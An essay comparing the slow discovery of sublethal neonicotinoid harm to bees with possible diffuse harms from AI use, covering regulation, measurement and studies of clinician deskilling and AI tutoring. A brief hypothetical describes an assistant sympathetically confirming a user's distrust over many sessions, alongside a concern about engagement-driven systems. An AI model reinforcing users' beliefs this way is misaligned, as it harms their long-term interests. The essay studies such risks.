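# Detecting slow, widely spread harms from AI systems after release: lessons from sublethal pesticide effects

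## How an insecticide passed its tests and was restricted decades later

Neonicotinoids are insecticides, chemically related to nicotine, that spread through the whole plant, including its pollen and nectar. Chemical companies began selling them in the early 1990s, after regulators had approved them based on tests that mostly counted dead insects. The doses bees encounter in treated fields seldom kill them outright. Over the following decades, beekeepers and then scientists gathered evidence that doses too small to kill a bee could impair its ability to navigate, learn and reproduce. Toxicologists call these sublethal effects, meaning damage to behaviour, physiology or reproduction that does not directly kill the exposed individual. In 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, 27 years after the first of them went on sale.

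Similarly, an AI system that many people use every day could do each of them a small harm that takes years to show, and a test before release could miss it. The insecticide case is useful for studying this problem because the chemistry, the honey yields, and the official advice and its reversals are all on record.

### Coated seed and the test it had to pass

A systemic insecticide travels in a plant's sap, whereas many older insecticides stay on the surface. When a seed company coats seeds with a systemic insecticide, the roots absorb it after sowing and the growing plant carries it into its leaves and flowers, which protects the crop for a long time without spraying. Bayer sold imidacloprid, the first widely sold neonicotinoid, to French farmers as a seed coating called Gaucho. *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees*, Maxim and van der Sluijs's history of the French dispute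 for the European Environment Agency, gives the dose as 0.7 milligrams per sunflower seed, or 56 to 70 grams per hectare. Gaucho was promoted as a way to reduce air pollution, because the dose was small and supposedly stayed in the soil.

To sell the coating in France, Bayer needed approval from the Ministry of Agriculture, which gave it on the advice of a panel of toxicologists called the Commission for Toxic Products. The applicant supplied the dossier of evidence. The panel had no fixed criteria for judging the quality of the studies in it, and often reviewed several dossiers at one meeting. In November 2003, the press published a letter in which the head of the ministry's pesticide office said that three officials had to deal with 20,000 applications a year and that the office could not do its job.

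Much of the evidence on bees was based on one measure, the LD50, which is the dose that kills half of the test animals within a set time, usually 48 hours for honeybees. A laboratory gives groups of bees different doses, by mouth or by contact, and counts the dead at the end of that time. If half of the bees die after swallowing 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) each, the LD50 is 10 nanograms per bee. A lower LD50 means a more toxic substance. The LD50 does not measure whether the surviving bees can still find their way home.

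Regulators then divided the amount of product a farmer would apply per hectare by the LD50. If the result, called the hazard quotient, exceeded a threshold, they asked for further trials, first in large tents and then in open fields. This calculation makes sense for a spray but is poorly suited to a coated seed, because the risk then depends on how much of the substance reaches the pollen and nectar.

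Bayer answered that bees would not come into contact with the substance at all. In 1993 the Commission for Toxic Products accepted this and advised in favour of Gaucho without consulting its own working group on honeybees. The approval therefore depended at least as much on a mistaken assumption about exposure (how much of a product an animal meets, for how long and in what form) as on any measurement of toxicity.

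### What the beekeepers saw

France authorised Gaucho for sugar beet in 1991, for maize in 1992 and for sunflowers in 1993. Farmers harvest sugar beet before it flowers, so bees have little reason to visit it, which may partly explain why nobody raised an alarm at first. But beekeepers rely on sunflowers for honey, and farmers first sowed sunflower seed coated with Gaucho in 1994.

That summer, after several days of foraging on the flowers, many bees did not return to their hives. Others gathered in small groups on the ground or hovered in front of the hive as if disoriented, and queens produced extra brood to make up for the missing foragers. In the years after 1994, sunflower honey yields in the affected apiaries were 40 to 70% below the earlier average, compared with a normal variation of about 10% up or down. Winter losses reached 30 to 50% of the hives, when beekeepers were used to losing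 5 to 10%.

These figures need some caution because Maxim and van der Sluijs took them from twenty beekeepers and from documents that beekeepers wrote during the dispute. They describe the apiaries that had trouble, not a random sample of French hives. The honey cooperatives' data show a similar pattern, with France Miel, which covers western France, having severe losses of sunflower honey from 1995 onwards. Colony losses barely showed in the national count of hives, which was 1,370,220 in 1994 and 1,360,973 in 2004, because beekeepers kept replacing the colonies they lost. The number of beekeepers fell from 84,800 to 68,800 over the same years, but it remains unclear how much of that fall was due to insecticides rather than bee diseases or the international honey market.

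After an ordinary poisoning, such as a spraying accident, beekeepers find dead and dying bees in front of the hive. From 1994 on, they mainly noticed that bees were missing, so they guessed that the insecticide was affecting how bees moved or found their way. A worker bee spends about three weeks working inside the hive and then forages outside until it dies, mostly within six kilometres of the hive but sometimes as far as twelve. If it gets lost, it dies of hunger or cold in a field, and the beekeeper sees a hive with too few foragers. A laboratory technician who counts dead bees in a cage after 48 hours sees nothing wrong, because caged bees do not have to find their way back to a hive.

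Research on the insect nervous system has since made the beekeepers' guess plausible. Neonicotinoids bind to and overstimulate nicotinic acetylcholine receptors, which respond to one of the main signalling chemicals in an insect's brain. A large dose paralyses and kills the insect. *The Sublethal Effects of Neonicotinoids on Honeybees* (Ahsan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that smaller doses disturb the same receptors in the brain regions that handle smell, memory and navigation, so that bees learn less well and become confused when foraging.

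### From a French ban to a European one

The beekeepers noticed that the trouble had begun the year coated sunflower seed was first sown and had grown with the area planted, so they asked Bayer about the toxicity of imidacloprid. Bayer ran trials in tents and open fields and reported no risk. Other scientists criticised the trials in 1997, and publicly employed researchers then investigated the question, some of whom later described pressure to drop it. In December 1997 the Commission for Toxic Products said it could neither confirm nor deny a link between Gaucho and the lost honey. Part of the difficulty was that Bayer's earlier method could not detect less than 10 parts per billion of imidacloprid, while a 1999 study by Bayer-funded scientists found 3.3 parts per billion in sunflower pollen and 1.9 in nectar.

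In January 1999, nearly five years after the first reports, the Minister of Agriculture, Jean Glavany, suspended the use of Gaucho on sunflowers. The ministry said the research had raised suspicions "without formally proving" that the product was responsible. Glavany relied on the precautionary principle, which allows an authority to act against a serious risk before the proof is complete.

The bees' troubles continued, which cast doubt on the idea that sunflowers grown from coated seed were the only cause. Scientists considered several other explanations. Bees might still be collecting pollen from maize grown from coated seed, which flowers at the same time as sunflowers. Imidacloprid might also be lingering in the soil, where untreated sunflowers could absorb it a year or more later. Bayer's own dossier gave half-lives of 188 and 249 days in two types of soil. Or the cause might be Régent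 TS, a rival seed coating containing a different insecticide, fipronil, which France had provisionally authorised in December 1995. All of these could be true at once, and scientists could not distinguish their effects using reports from the field.

In 2001 the ministry set up a scientific committee to study the possible causes together. The committee reviewed 338 publications. For bees of different ages and roles, it compared the concentration of imidacloprid probably present in their food with the concentration expected to have no effect, lethal or sublethal, a comparison that could not be made from the LD50. In 2003 the committee concluded that sunflowers grown from coated seed posed a significant risk to bees of several ages, and that maize grown from coated seed was a concern for nurse bees, which eat pollen inside the hive.

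Meanwhile, the ministry had renewed the maize authorisation in January 2002 for ten years. The minister had argued that bees do not visit maize to make honey because it has no nectar. Maize does lack nectar, but bees collect its pollen. The ban on coated maize came in July 2004, after the highest administrative court had twice told the ministry to reconsider.

Outside France, sales had been growing. More than 120 countries had registered imidacloprid by 2010, although a few other European governments had also suspended coated seed, partly because sowing machines threw up toxic dust. In December 2013, the European Union restricted three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees. It banned their outdoor use on crops in 2018 and banned a fourth neonicotinoid, thiacloprid, in 2019, according to the timeline in van der Sluijs's *Regulatory science & precaution*.

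The science was still unsettled when the EU first restricted neonicotinoids in 2013. In *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning neonicotinoid insecticides*, Godfray, Blacquière and colleagues (2014) tried to summarise the evidence without taking a side on policy, and sent their draft to farmers' representatives, the chemical industry and environmental groups for comment. They were certain that coated seed typically puts insecticide into pollen and nectar, and that the concentrations are nearly always some way below those that would kill bees immediately. They could not say whether the sublethal doses bees receive in the field harm individuals, and then colonies, enough to reduce whole populations. Parasites, disease, bad weather and habitat loss were also hurting pollinators. They also found clear evidence that neonicotinoids are valuable to farmers, and critics of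 the restriction argued that this value outweighed any harm. The EU, like France in 1999, acted on a strong suspicion of harm, knowing the mechanism but not the size of the effect.

### Where neonicotinoids stand in late 2026

The European bans left many uses of neonicotinoids legal. Van der Sluijs, who thinks the bans came too late and cover too little, lists emergency authorisations, sprays against flies in cattle sheds, flea treatments for pets, and exports to countries without a ban. He also points to substitutes that act in the same way, such as flupyradifurone, which the EU authorised in 2015. Acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid, also remains legal in the EU.

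France had banned acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, which farmers elsewhere in Europe may use (France-Guyane, *Acétamipride et flupyradifurone*, 2026). On 21 July 2026, its parliament passed an emergency farming law that allows exceptions to the ban for certain crops (David, *Le Sénat approuve le projet de loi d’urgence agricole*, 2026). Hazelnut growers may get acetamiprid, and growers of apples, cherries and sugar beet may get flupyradifurone, once the food safety agency Anses has ruled on each. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August while acknowledging that both substances affect pollinating insects (LCP, *Acétamipride*). A bill to restore the ban failed in committee in October (LCP, *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission*).

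On 24 November, a supervisory council backed the exception for flupyradifurone on sugar beet despite the reservations of the national agricultural research institute, according to *Betteraves sucrières* (2026), a report by the campaign group Générations Futures. Boursorama's *L'Anses rendra mi-janvier sa décision sur la réintroduction d'un insecticide* (2026) reports that Anses was not ready to rule that day and expects to do so in mid-January. RTL's *On laisse faire la nature* (2026) covers some organic growers in northern France who say they can do without such products, though the work is heavier and the harvests smaller.

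EU policy is moving in conflicting directions. PAN Europe, another campaign group, reported in *Acetamiprid in food* (2026) that the European Parliament's Environment Committee voted on 1 December against a Commission plan to allow more acetamiprid residue in several foods, including honey. According to Boren's *Farming lobby's private pitch to weaken EU pesticide rules* (2026), the Commission also wants to remove the end date from most pesticide approvals, whereas regulators now reassess each active substance every 10 to 15 years. The United States has no federal equivalent of the European outdoor ban, but some states have gone further than the federal government. In 2023 New York passed a law banning most neonicotinoid-coated maize, soybean and wheat seed from 2029.

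### How AI systems reach the public

In most places, developers can release most AI systems without anything like the French ministry's permission. Before release, the developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers, measure how well the model reasons and writes code, how often it gives false answers, and whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The large developers publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Users then get access through an app or through other companies' products that connect to the model. Some uses do require formal permission, such as diagnostic software that a company sells as a medical device, but a general chatbot usually does not need it.

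Like an AI developer, Bayer supplied the evidence on its own product. But the ministry could refuse permission or withdraw it later, so beekeepers could petition the ministry and challenge its decision in court. A system card describes one model at one moment. The developer may alter or replace that model within months, so an effect that takes years to build up could easily outlast the version the card describes.

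The beekeepers were well placed to notice a slow harm. They opened their hives regularly, remembered what an ordinary year looked like, and lost money in a bad one. Even so, the European ban on outdoor use came 24 years after their first reports. It is harder to say who would notice a harm of this kind from an AI system, how, or how soon. A teacher or a family doctor might, but neither would usually know which systems a person uses, or how much, and the person may not clearly remember how things were before.

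## What a diffuse sublethal harm is, and whether the idea applies to AI

Maxim and van der Sluijs explain that a sublethal effect is acute if it follows a single dose and chronic if it follows repeated ones. The review *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* describes a 2012 experiment that found an acute effect. Henry and colleagues fed honeybees one dose of the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam, equal to 27% of the LD50, and released them a kilometre from their nest. The dosed bees were less likely to return than undosed ones.

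Those researchers knew which bees had taken the dose and how many to expect back. The harm that the French beekeepers suspected was harder to see because each exposure did little, many bees were exposed, and the consequences showed only later. Each of these properties can occur alone, but a diffuse sublethal harm from an AI system would have all three.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines longitudinal effects as impacts that grow, or first appear, as a person goes on using a system. In one of its examples, a user mentions depressive thoughts to a chatbot. A reviewer can judge the chatbot's response from a single session, but has to compare many sessions to see whether the user is getting worse. In the experiment behind *Tailored to you* (2026), several effects of chatbot use changed gradually with the number of sessions, in every experimental group. Participants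 felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, though neither change is a harm in itself.

### Telling it apart from other harms

| Kind of harm | Loss to each person | How many people | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute incident | Usually plain to see | One or a few | At once or soon after |
| Rare severe injury | Large | A few among many users | Varies |
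| Sudden catastrophe | Very large | Very many | At once |
| Diffuse sublethal harm | Small | Very many | Late |
| Unwelcome social change | Disputed | Very many | Gradually |

An acute incident, such as an assistant revealing a private document, leaves an answer that someone can copy and investigate. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, contrast this with a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant confirms the same story, and the person may find it harder to consider any other. Li and colleagues call this accumulative AI risk, meaning risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of a user's exchanges with a system. They use the example, which they say is hypothetical,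 to explain why a sample of acceptable answers does not show that years of use are safe.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt asks regulators to prepare for sudden catastrophes, which are at the other extreme. Kolt also observes that the organisations building AI systems do not bear the diffuse harms to society, and so have little reason to prevent them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" path to catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt collapse, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. In the paper's 2040 scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses leave the world unable to cope with a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. But a diffuse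 harm need not lead to collapse. A population could become slightly worse at remembering things and stay that way indefinitely. Evidence of many small harms is therefore not yet evidence for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which also requires that the harms make one another worse.

The hardest distinction is between a harm and a social change that some people dislike. After pocket calculators became cheap, many people stopped practising long division. Whether that harmed them depends on what they needed long division for, which can't be determined from a test score. Li and colleagues make the same point about AI, since people often ask for advice because they want to change. They conclude that anyone alleging harm must name the bad outcome and defend the standard by which they judge it bad.

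### Two calculations with 1.2 billion users

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use an AI system and that it harms one in every 1,000 of them, or 1.2 million people. A trial with 500 users would contain 0.5 cases on average. The chance that no one in the trial is harmed is 0.999^500, or about 0.61, so roughly six in ten such trials would contain no cases.

Doctors may trace a severe and unusual injury to the system from a handful of patients, but they are much less likely to do so for a condition that people often develop anyway. Suppose that 5% of people become depressed in a given year and that the system adds one case per 1,000 users. The trial would contain 25.5 cases on average instead of 25. Each victim in this second version suffers a lot, but the harm is still diffuse because the cause can't be identified from any single case.

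Now suppose instead that the system lowers some skill in everyone by 0.05 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ from the average. On an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points, that would be three quarters of a point, which nobody would notice in themselves or in a friend.

If the skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the whole curve moves down without changing shape, the share of people scoring more than 2 SD below the old average rises from about 2.28% to about 2.56%, because that cutoff is only 1.95 SD below the new average. The increase of 0.28 percentage points is about 3.4 million of the 1.2 billion users. The number of people scoring more than 2 SD above the old average falls by about 3.1 million.

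The 3.4 million were already close to the cutoff, and each lost 0.05 SD, like everyone else, so it would be misleading to call them badly harmed. The figure matters if being below the cutoff has consequences, for instance if people below it cannot follow the instructions on a medicine. The calculation also assumes that everyone loses equally. If half the users lost 0.05 SD and the other half gained as much, the average would not change, and a study of the average alone would detect no effect.

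Both harms are invented. The calculations show only that an effect can be too small for an ordinary trial to detect and still matter when multiplied by the number of users.

### How a colony can fail while its bees stay alive

In these examples, the total harm is the sum of what individuals lose. A bee colony can also suffer harm that this sum doesn't include. Maxim and van der Sluijs describe the colony as a superorganism because its members have separate jobs and depend on one another to survive. Damage to the bees that do one job can therefore disrupt the whole colony.

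Bryden, Gill and colleagues (2013), in *Chronic sublethal stress causes bee colony failure*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They divided the workers into healthy bees, S, and impaired bees, I, and defined the colony's working strength as

N = S + cI

where c is the fraction of a healthy bee's work that an impaired bee still does. If 40 bees in a colony of 100 are impaired and c is 0.5, then N is 80, although anyone counting the bees would still find 100. New bees emerge at a rate proportional to N, because it takes workers to raise them. Each bee's risk of dying increases as N falls, because a weak colony is worse at finding food, keeping warm and defending itself. Impairment thus reduces births and increases deaths, and both reduce N further. A colony with enough healthy workers can absorb the damage and keep growing. Past a tipping point it declines.

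The researchers then kept 16 bumblebee colonies in a laboratory for 42 days and gave eight of them sugar solution containing 10 parts per billion of imidacloprid. All the colonies grew at a similar rate for about three weeks, after which the treated ones shrank while the untreated ones kept growing. A study that ended on day 20 would have found little difference in colony size. The model also fitted the daily births and deaths much better than two alternatives, one in which stress simply killed more adult bees and one in which the insecticide killed larvae.

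The experiment was harsher than life near a sunflower field. The dose was about five times the concentration that Bayer-funded scientists had measured in sunflower nectar, and the bees could not dilute it by foraging elsewhere. In an earlier experiment with the same concentration, colonies whose bumblebees could forage outdoors kept growing. The best-fitting value of c was only about 0.003, which means that an impaired bee did almost no work, so the damage was substantial even though it was sublethal.

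Honeybee colonies, which are much larger, can hide damage for longer. In *Honeybee colonies compensate for pesticide-induced effects on royal jelly composition* (2021), the neonicotinoid clothianidin killed more larvae as the dose increased, but the number of older brood in sealed cells stayed stable because the colonies started more brood. In simulations of full-sized colonies, this extra effort led to fewer new colonies and poorer long-term survival. *Shift in distribution of division of labour in chronically stressed honeybee colonies* (2024) found no major change at colony level until researchers exposed the colonies to cold. The stressed colonies then had fewer nurse bees and more deaths than the others. Explanations of how such damage builds up to a collapse remain largely hypothetical, according to *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (2025).

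A worker bee's loss matters to a beekeeper mainly through its effect on the colony, whereas a person's loss matters even if everyone else makes up for it. But some harms to people are visible only across a group. The AI policy writer Miranda Bogen gives an example from hiring in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). If a program openly rejects a candidate, the candidate can see the decision. If it consistently ranks certain candidates lower, each gets what looks like an ordinary rejection, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares many rankings.

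### The argument from pesticides to AI

The argument that AI could repeat the history of neonicotinoids has five premises:

1. A product can do harm at exposures too low to cause the injury that its tests count.
2. Repeated use of AI systems changes people in ways that a single session does not show.
3. Some of these changes are bad for them.
4. Developers' tests before release do not measure these changes.
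5. Nobody else is keeping the kind of watch that would soon reveal them.

If all five are true, AI systems are doing harm that nobody has yet measured.

The pesticide record supports the first premise, but we can't use it to estimate how often such harm occurs. Historians write about neonicotinoids and asbestos because they went wrong, and rarely about products that passed a short test and turned out to be harmless. There was also a specific reason to worry about bees, since neonicotinoids are made to kill insects. Developers generally build AI systems to be useful to the people who use them, so an argument that these systems cause harm has to explain how. One possibility is that a system designed to keep people engaged may satisfy their immediate wishes but harm their long-term interests. Mitchell and colleagues report this concern about recommender systems, the programs that choose what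 to show people online.

Repeated use plausibly changes people, and this has some experimental support, such as the growing closeness in *Tailored to you*. The claim that these changes are harmful is the weakest part of the argument. Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, and a four-week trial that found no significant effect of the kinds of chatbot use it assigned.

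The premise about testing is largely right. Mitchell and colleagues say safety research has concentrated on what can be seen at one point in time. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare existing experiments on AI's effects to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. They also found no nationally representative survey linking AI use to health outcomes. Developers may have relevant evidence they have not published, so the last premise applies only to evidence outsiders can see.

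The argument justifies measuring these effects, but restricting a particular system would require evidence for the third premise.

### Where an AI system differs from an insecticide

Toxicologists can measure the dose a bee swallows in nanograms, but AI has no agreed unit of dose. An hour with a chatbot might mean debugging a program or discussing a divorce, and the chatbot adapts its answers to each person. Parikh and colleagues therefore propose recording which systems people can reach, which they use, how heavily, for what purpose and how dependent they become. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) gives a different list, including the number of systems in use and the age at exposure.

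Šucha also distinguishes three ways exposures might accumulate. Their effects might add up, they might reinforce one another, or they might appear only once exposure crosses a threshold. If effects add up from the first minute of use, hundreds of millions of light users may be at risk, whereas if there is a threshold, researchers should concentrate on the heaviest users. Parikh and colleagues add that moderate use might help people while extreme use harms them, so more exposure need not mean more harm.

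People with no exposure are also hard to find. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, which comes from using an AI system, from ambient exposure, which comes from living among institutions that use one. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have an insurance claim decided by an algorithm. Comparing users with non-users could therefore make AI's total effect look smaller than it is.

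Imidacloprid was the same molecule in 1994 and in 2018, but by the time a study of an AI system's long-term effects is finished, the developer may have replaced the model. Frequent changes can protect people, because an update may remove a model's harmful behavior before it has done much damage. An effect that comes from something all the models share, such as always having a fluent answer available, would persist through updates.

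Bees gain no more from a treated sunflower than from an untreated one, and they cannot decide to avoid it. People choose to use AI systems and often benefit from them, so any harm has to be weighed against those benefits. Choice also makes causes harder to identify. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, in which case heavy users would be lonelier even if chatbots had no effect. But people, unlike bees, can describe their experience, complain about it and stop using the system.

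A restriction on what a chatbot may write affects speech in a way that a ban on coated seed does not, because it limits what people can read and ask. Bogen accepts this as a real difference, and also notes that small adjustments can change how safe a model is, while the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said that thinking about the internet had moved from a framework of rights to one of public health, and that the two are hard to reconcile because their supporters use different words for the same things.

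The last difference should make AI harms easier to find. Bayer could not control where bees foraged, and no two test fields were alike. An AI developer has detailed records of use and can withhold a feature from a random holdout group of users, then compare them with everyone else. Outsiders can't do this because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, companies control the data on their own products. They also note that usage logs leave out people who don't use the product. A good experiment is therefore technically easy for the company, but it has to be willing to run the experiment for long enough, measure something other than continued use, and publish the result.

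### Asbestos, forever chemicals and social media

Bogen observes that every analogy for AI is also an argument about who should control it. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons suggests arms control and a small group of security-cleared experts, while comparing it to electricity suggests building infrastructure and not hindering innovation. The analogies with slow harms also lead to different policies.

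Zittrain compares AI to asbestos, a useful building material that turned out to cause cancer. Mathias (2019), in *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*, quotes him telling a medical conference that AI was everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it". At that stage he worried mostly about hidden errors. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directed, summarised his example of students tricking image software into identifying a cat as guacamole. In the Crimson interview he broadened the comparison and stressed how hard AI would be to remove once companies had built it into their products. The practical lesson is to record where AI is used and to make it replaceable. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a developer can change or withdraw a model remotely, while workers have to remove asbestos building by building.

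Bogen prefers the example of PFAS, the long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Bogen's main recommendation, taken from a 1983 US National Research Council report, is to separate risk assessment from risk management. Scientists should first estimate how harmful something is and how sure they are, and officials should then decide openly how much risk to accept. Without this separation, a political choice can pass for a scientific finding. Even the scientific stage depends on assumptions. For example, estimates of the risk from low doses of radiation depend heavily on whether scientists assume that every dose adds some risk or that there is a safe threshold.

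The comparison with PFAS is a good guide to arguing about uncertain evidence, but it describes AI less well. PFAS remain in water and blood for years, and no one knows whether the effects of using a chatbot would persist in the same way after a person stopped.

Social media resembles AI most closely. In both cases people choose what to use, the product responds to them, speech is at stake and a company holds the data. Bogen says the comparison points towards rules on content and accountability for large platforms. Li and colleagues conclude from it that researchers should follow individuals over time, because the same use can accompany better moods in one teenager and worse moods in another. They use social media to identify mechanisms to test, without assuming that AI will have the same effects. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and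 Government* (2026), Zittrain predicts that AI companies will repeat the platforms' argument that liability for everything their products produce would make those products too expensive to run.

Unlike social media, the insecticide had to pass a formal safety test, so the pesticide case is most useful for thinking about tests and evidence. Social media is a better guide to how AI might affect people.

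### What would count against a claim of diffuse harm

A sceptic may object that nobody can refute a claim of diffuse harm. If a study finds no effect, defenders of the claim can say that the effect was too small to detect, that the study was too short or that the group was compensating. They can also cite the bee model by Bryden and colleagues, in which one of two similarly stressed colonies can fail while the other survives. On that model, even a weak link between stress and failure does not show that the stressor is harmless.

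The objection is fair when someone claims only that AI is harming people somehow. But if the claim names an outcome, a group of people, a period and a size, evidence can count against it. For example, the outcome may have begun to worsen before the system became available, or worsened just as much among people with little exposure. People randomly assigned to go without the system may do no better than the rest. If the claim is that harm increases with use, heavier use may make no difference.

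Šucha gives tests of this kind for each of five suspected harms. One suspected harm is that people who let AI make many of their decisions become worse at deciding in general. That claim would be weakened if they still decided just as well in areas where they had delegated nothing. The claim that AI-driven feeds shorten attention would be weakened if long-term studies found no change beyond what people's existing traits explain, or if attention fully recovered.

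Researchers have already tested narrow claims about neonicotinoids in this way, and some have failed. *Honey Bee Colony Health in Thiamethoxam‐Treated Sugar Beet Fields* (2025) reports no consistent harm to colonies, and only one site had fewer adult bees late in the season. This is unsurprising because farmers harvest sugar beet before it flowers, and it does not show that coated sunflower seed is safe. In *Effects of Thiamethoxam-Dressed Oilseed Rape Seeds and Nosema ceranae on Colonies* (2022), a small field study in Spain, exposed colonies did not collapse and compensated by producing more workers. That is evidence against the claim that treating oilseed rape seed with thiamethoxam destroys colonies, but not against claims of subtler harms.

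Someone whose claim of harm has failed can always claim a smaller effect instead. With 1.2 billion users, even a fall of 0.01 SD would put about 650,000 more people below the cutoff of minus 2 SD, so the smaller claim may still sound alarming. Researchers can address this by agreeing with those who make the claim, before the study, on the smallest effect that would justify action, and by making the study large enough to detect it. If the study finds no effect of that size, those who made the claim should give it up.

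## Possible slow harms from AI and the evidence for them

Researchers have measured AI's effects on doctors' skill, students' learning, loneliness, personal judgement and the variety of what people write. Most of their studies cover effects that appear during use or soon afterwards. Few show whether an effect lasts for months or persists after people stop using the system, and almost none show whether it is common enough to change a whole population. Several found no harm or a benefit.

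### Doctors who get used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer, so a lasting fall would matter to patients.

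Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was on some days and off others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The European Commission and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded the study. Some of the researchers had received fees or equipment from Olympus, which makes the tool.

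The study's main weakness is that AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried in the second period, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

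In the same study, colonoscopies done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. A loss of skill alone does not easily explain this. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

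A Norwegian study has since followed doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

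| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. But the study can't exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after giving up the tool, and others may have improved through practice, which would hide a loss.

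The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in attention better than forgotten skill. The Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but warn that doctors' skills may change for other reasons over that long a period.

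*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Meanwhile, evidence has grown that AI helps while doctors are using it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals and reports that the tool raised detection among doctors of every skill level.

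There is one sign of a short-term loss, no good evidence of a lasting one, and no evidence about the profession as a whole. No trial has randomly assigned doctors, rather than just patients or days, to work with or without AI and then tested both groups unaided after a year or more. The veterans' hospitals would be a good place to start, since the ones that received the tool were chosen at random.

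### Students who get explanations and students who get answers

Whether a student asks AI to explain a problem or to solve it seems to matter a great deal. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. The practice results alone would have suggested that unrestricted access helped.

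Two randomised trials reported in 2026 tested the more careful kind of tutor in schools, and scores rose in both. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs with a version of Gemini that usually replied with guiding questions and gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages. The classrooms with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

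Stronger students gained the most. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for a student who began one SD above the average, and only about 0.06 SD for one who began one SD below it. Google ran the trial of its own product, though an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests. The trial lasted eight weeks, which is a more serious limit for studying slow effects. Students learned more during that time, but this is little evidence of how they would do after several years with a tutor always available.

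In a much longer trial in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned grades in 18 middle schools either to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, a learning website with an AI tutor called Khanmigo, or to continue their usual remedial lessons. The trial ran for two school years. Funding came from two Canadian research councils, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the poverty research centre J-PAL. Assignment to the program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor.

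The median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence that two years of access to a restrained tutor did not visibly lower mathematics scores, but poor evidence about the effects of two years of heavy use. The tutor's effect also can't be separated from that of the extra practice, because students received both.

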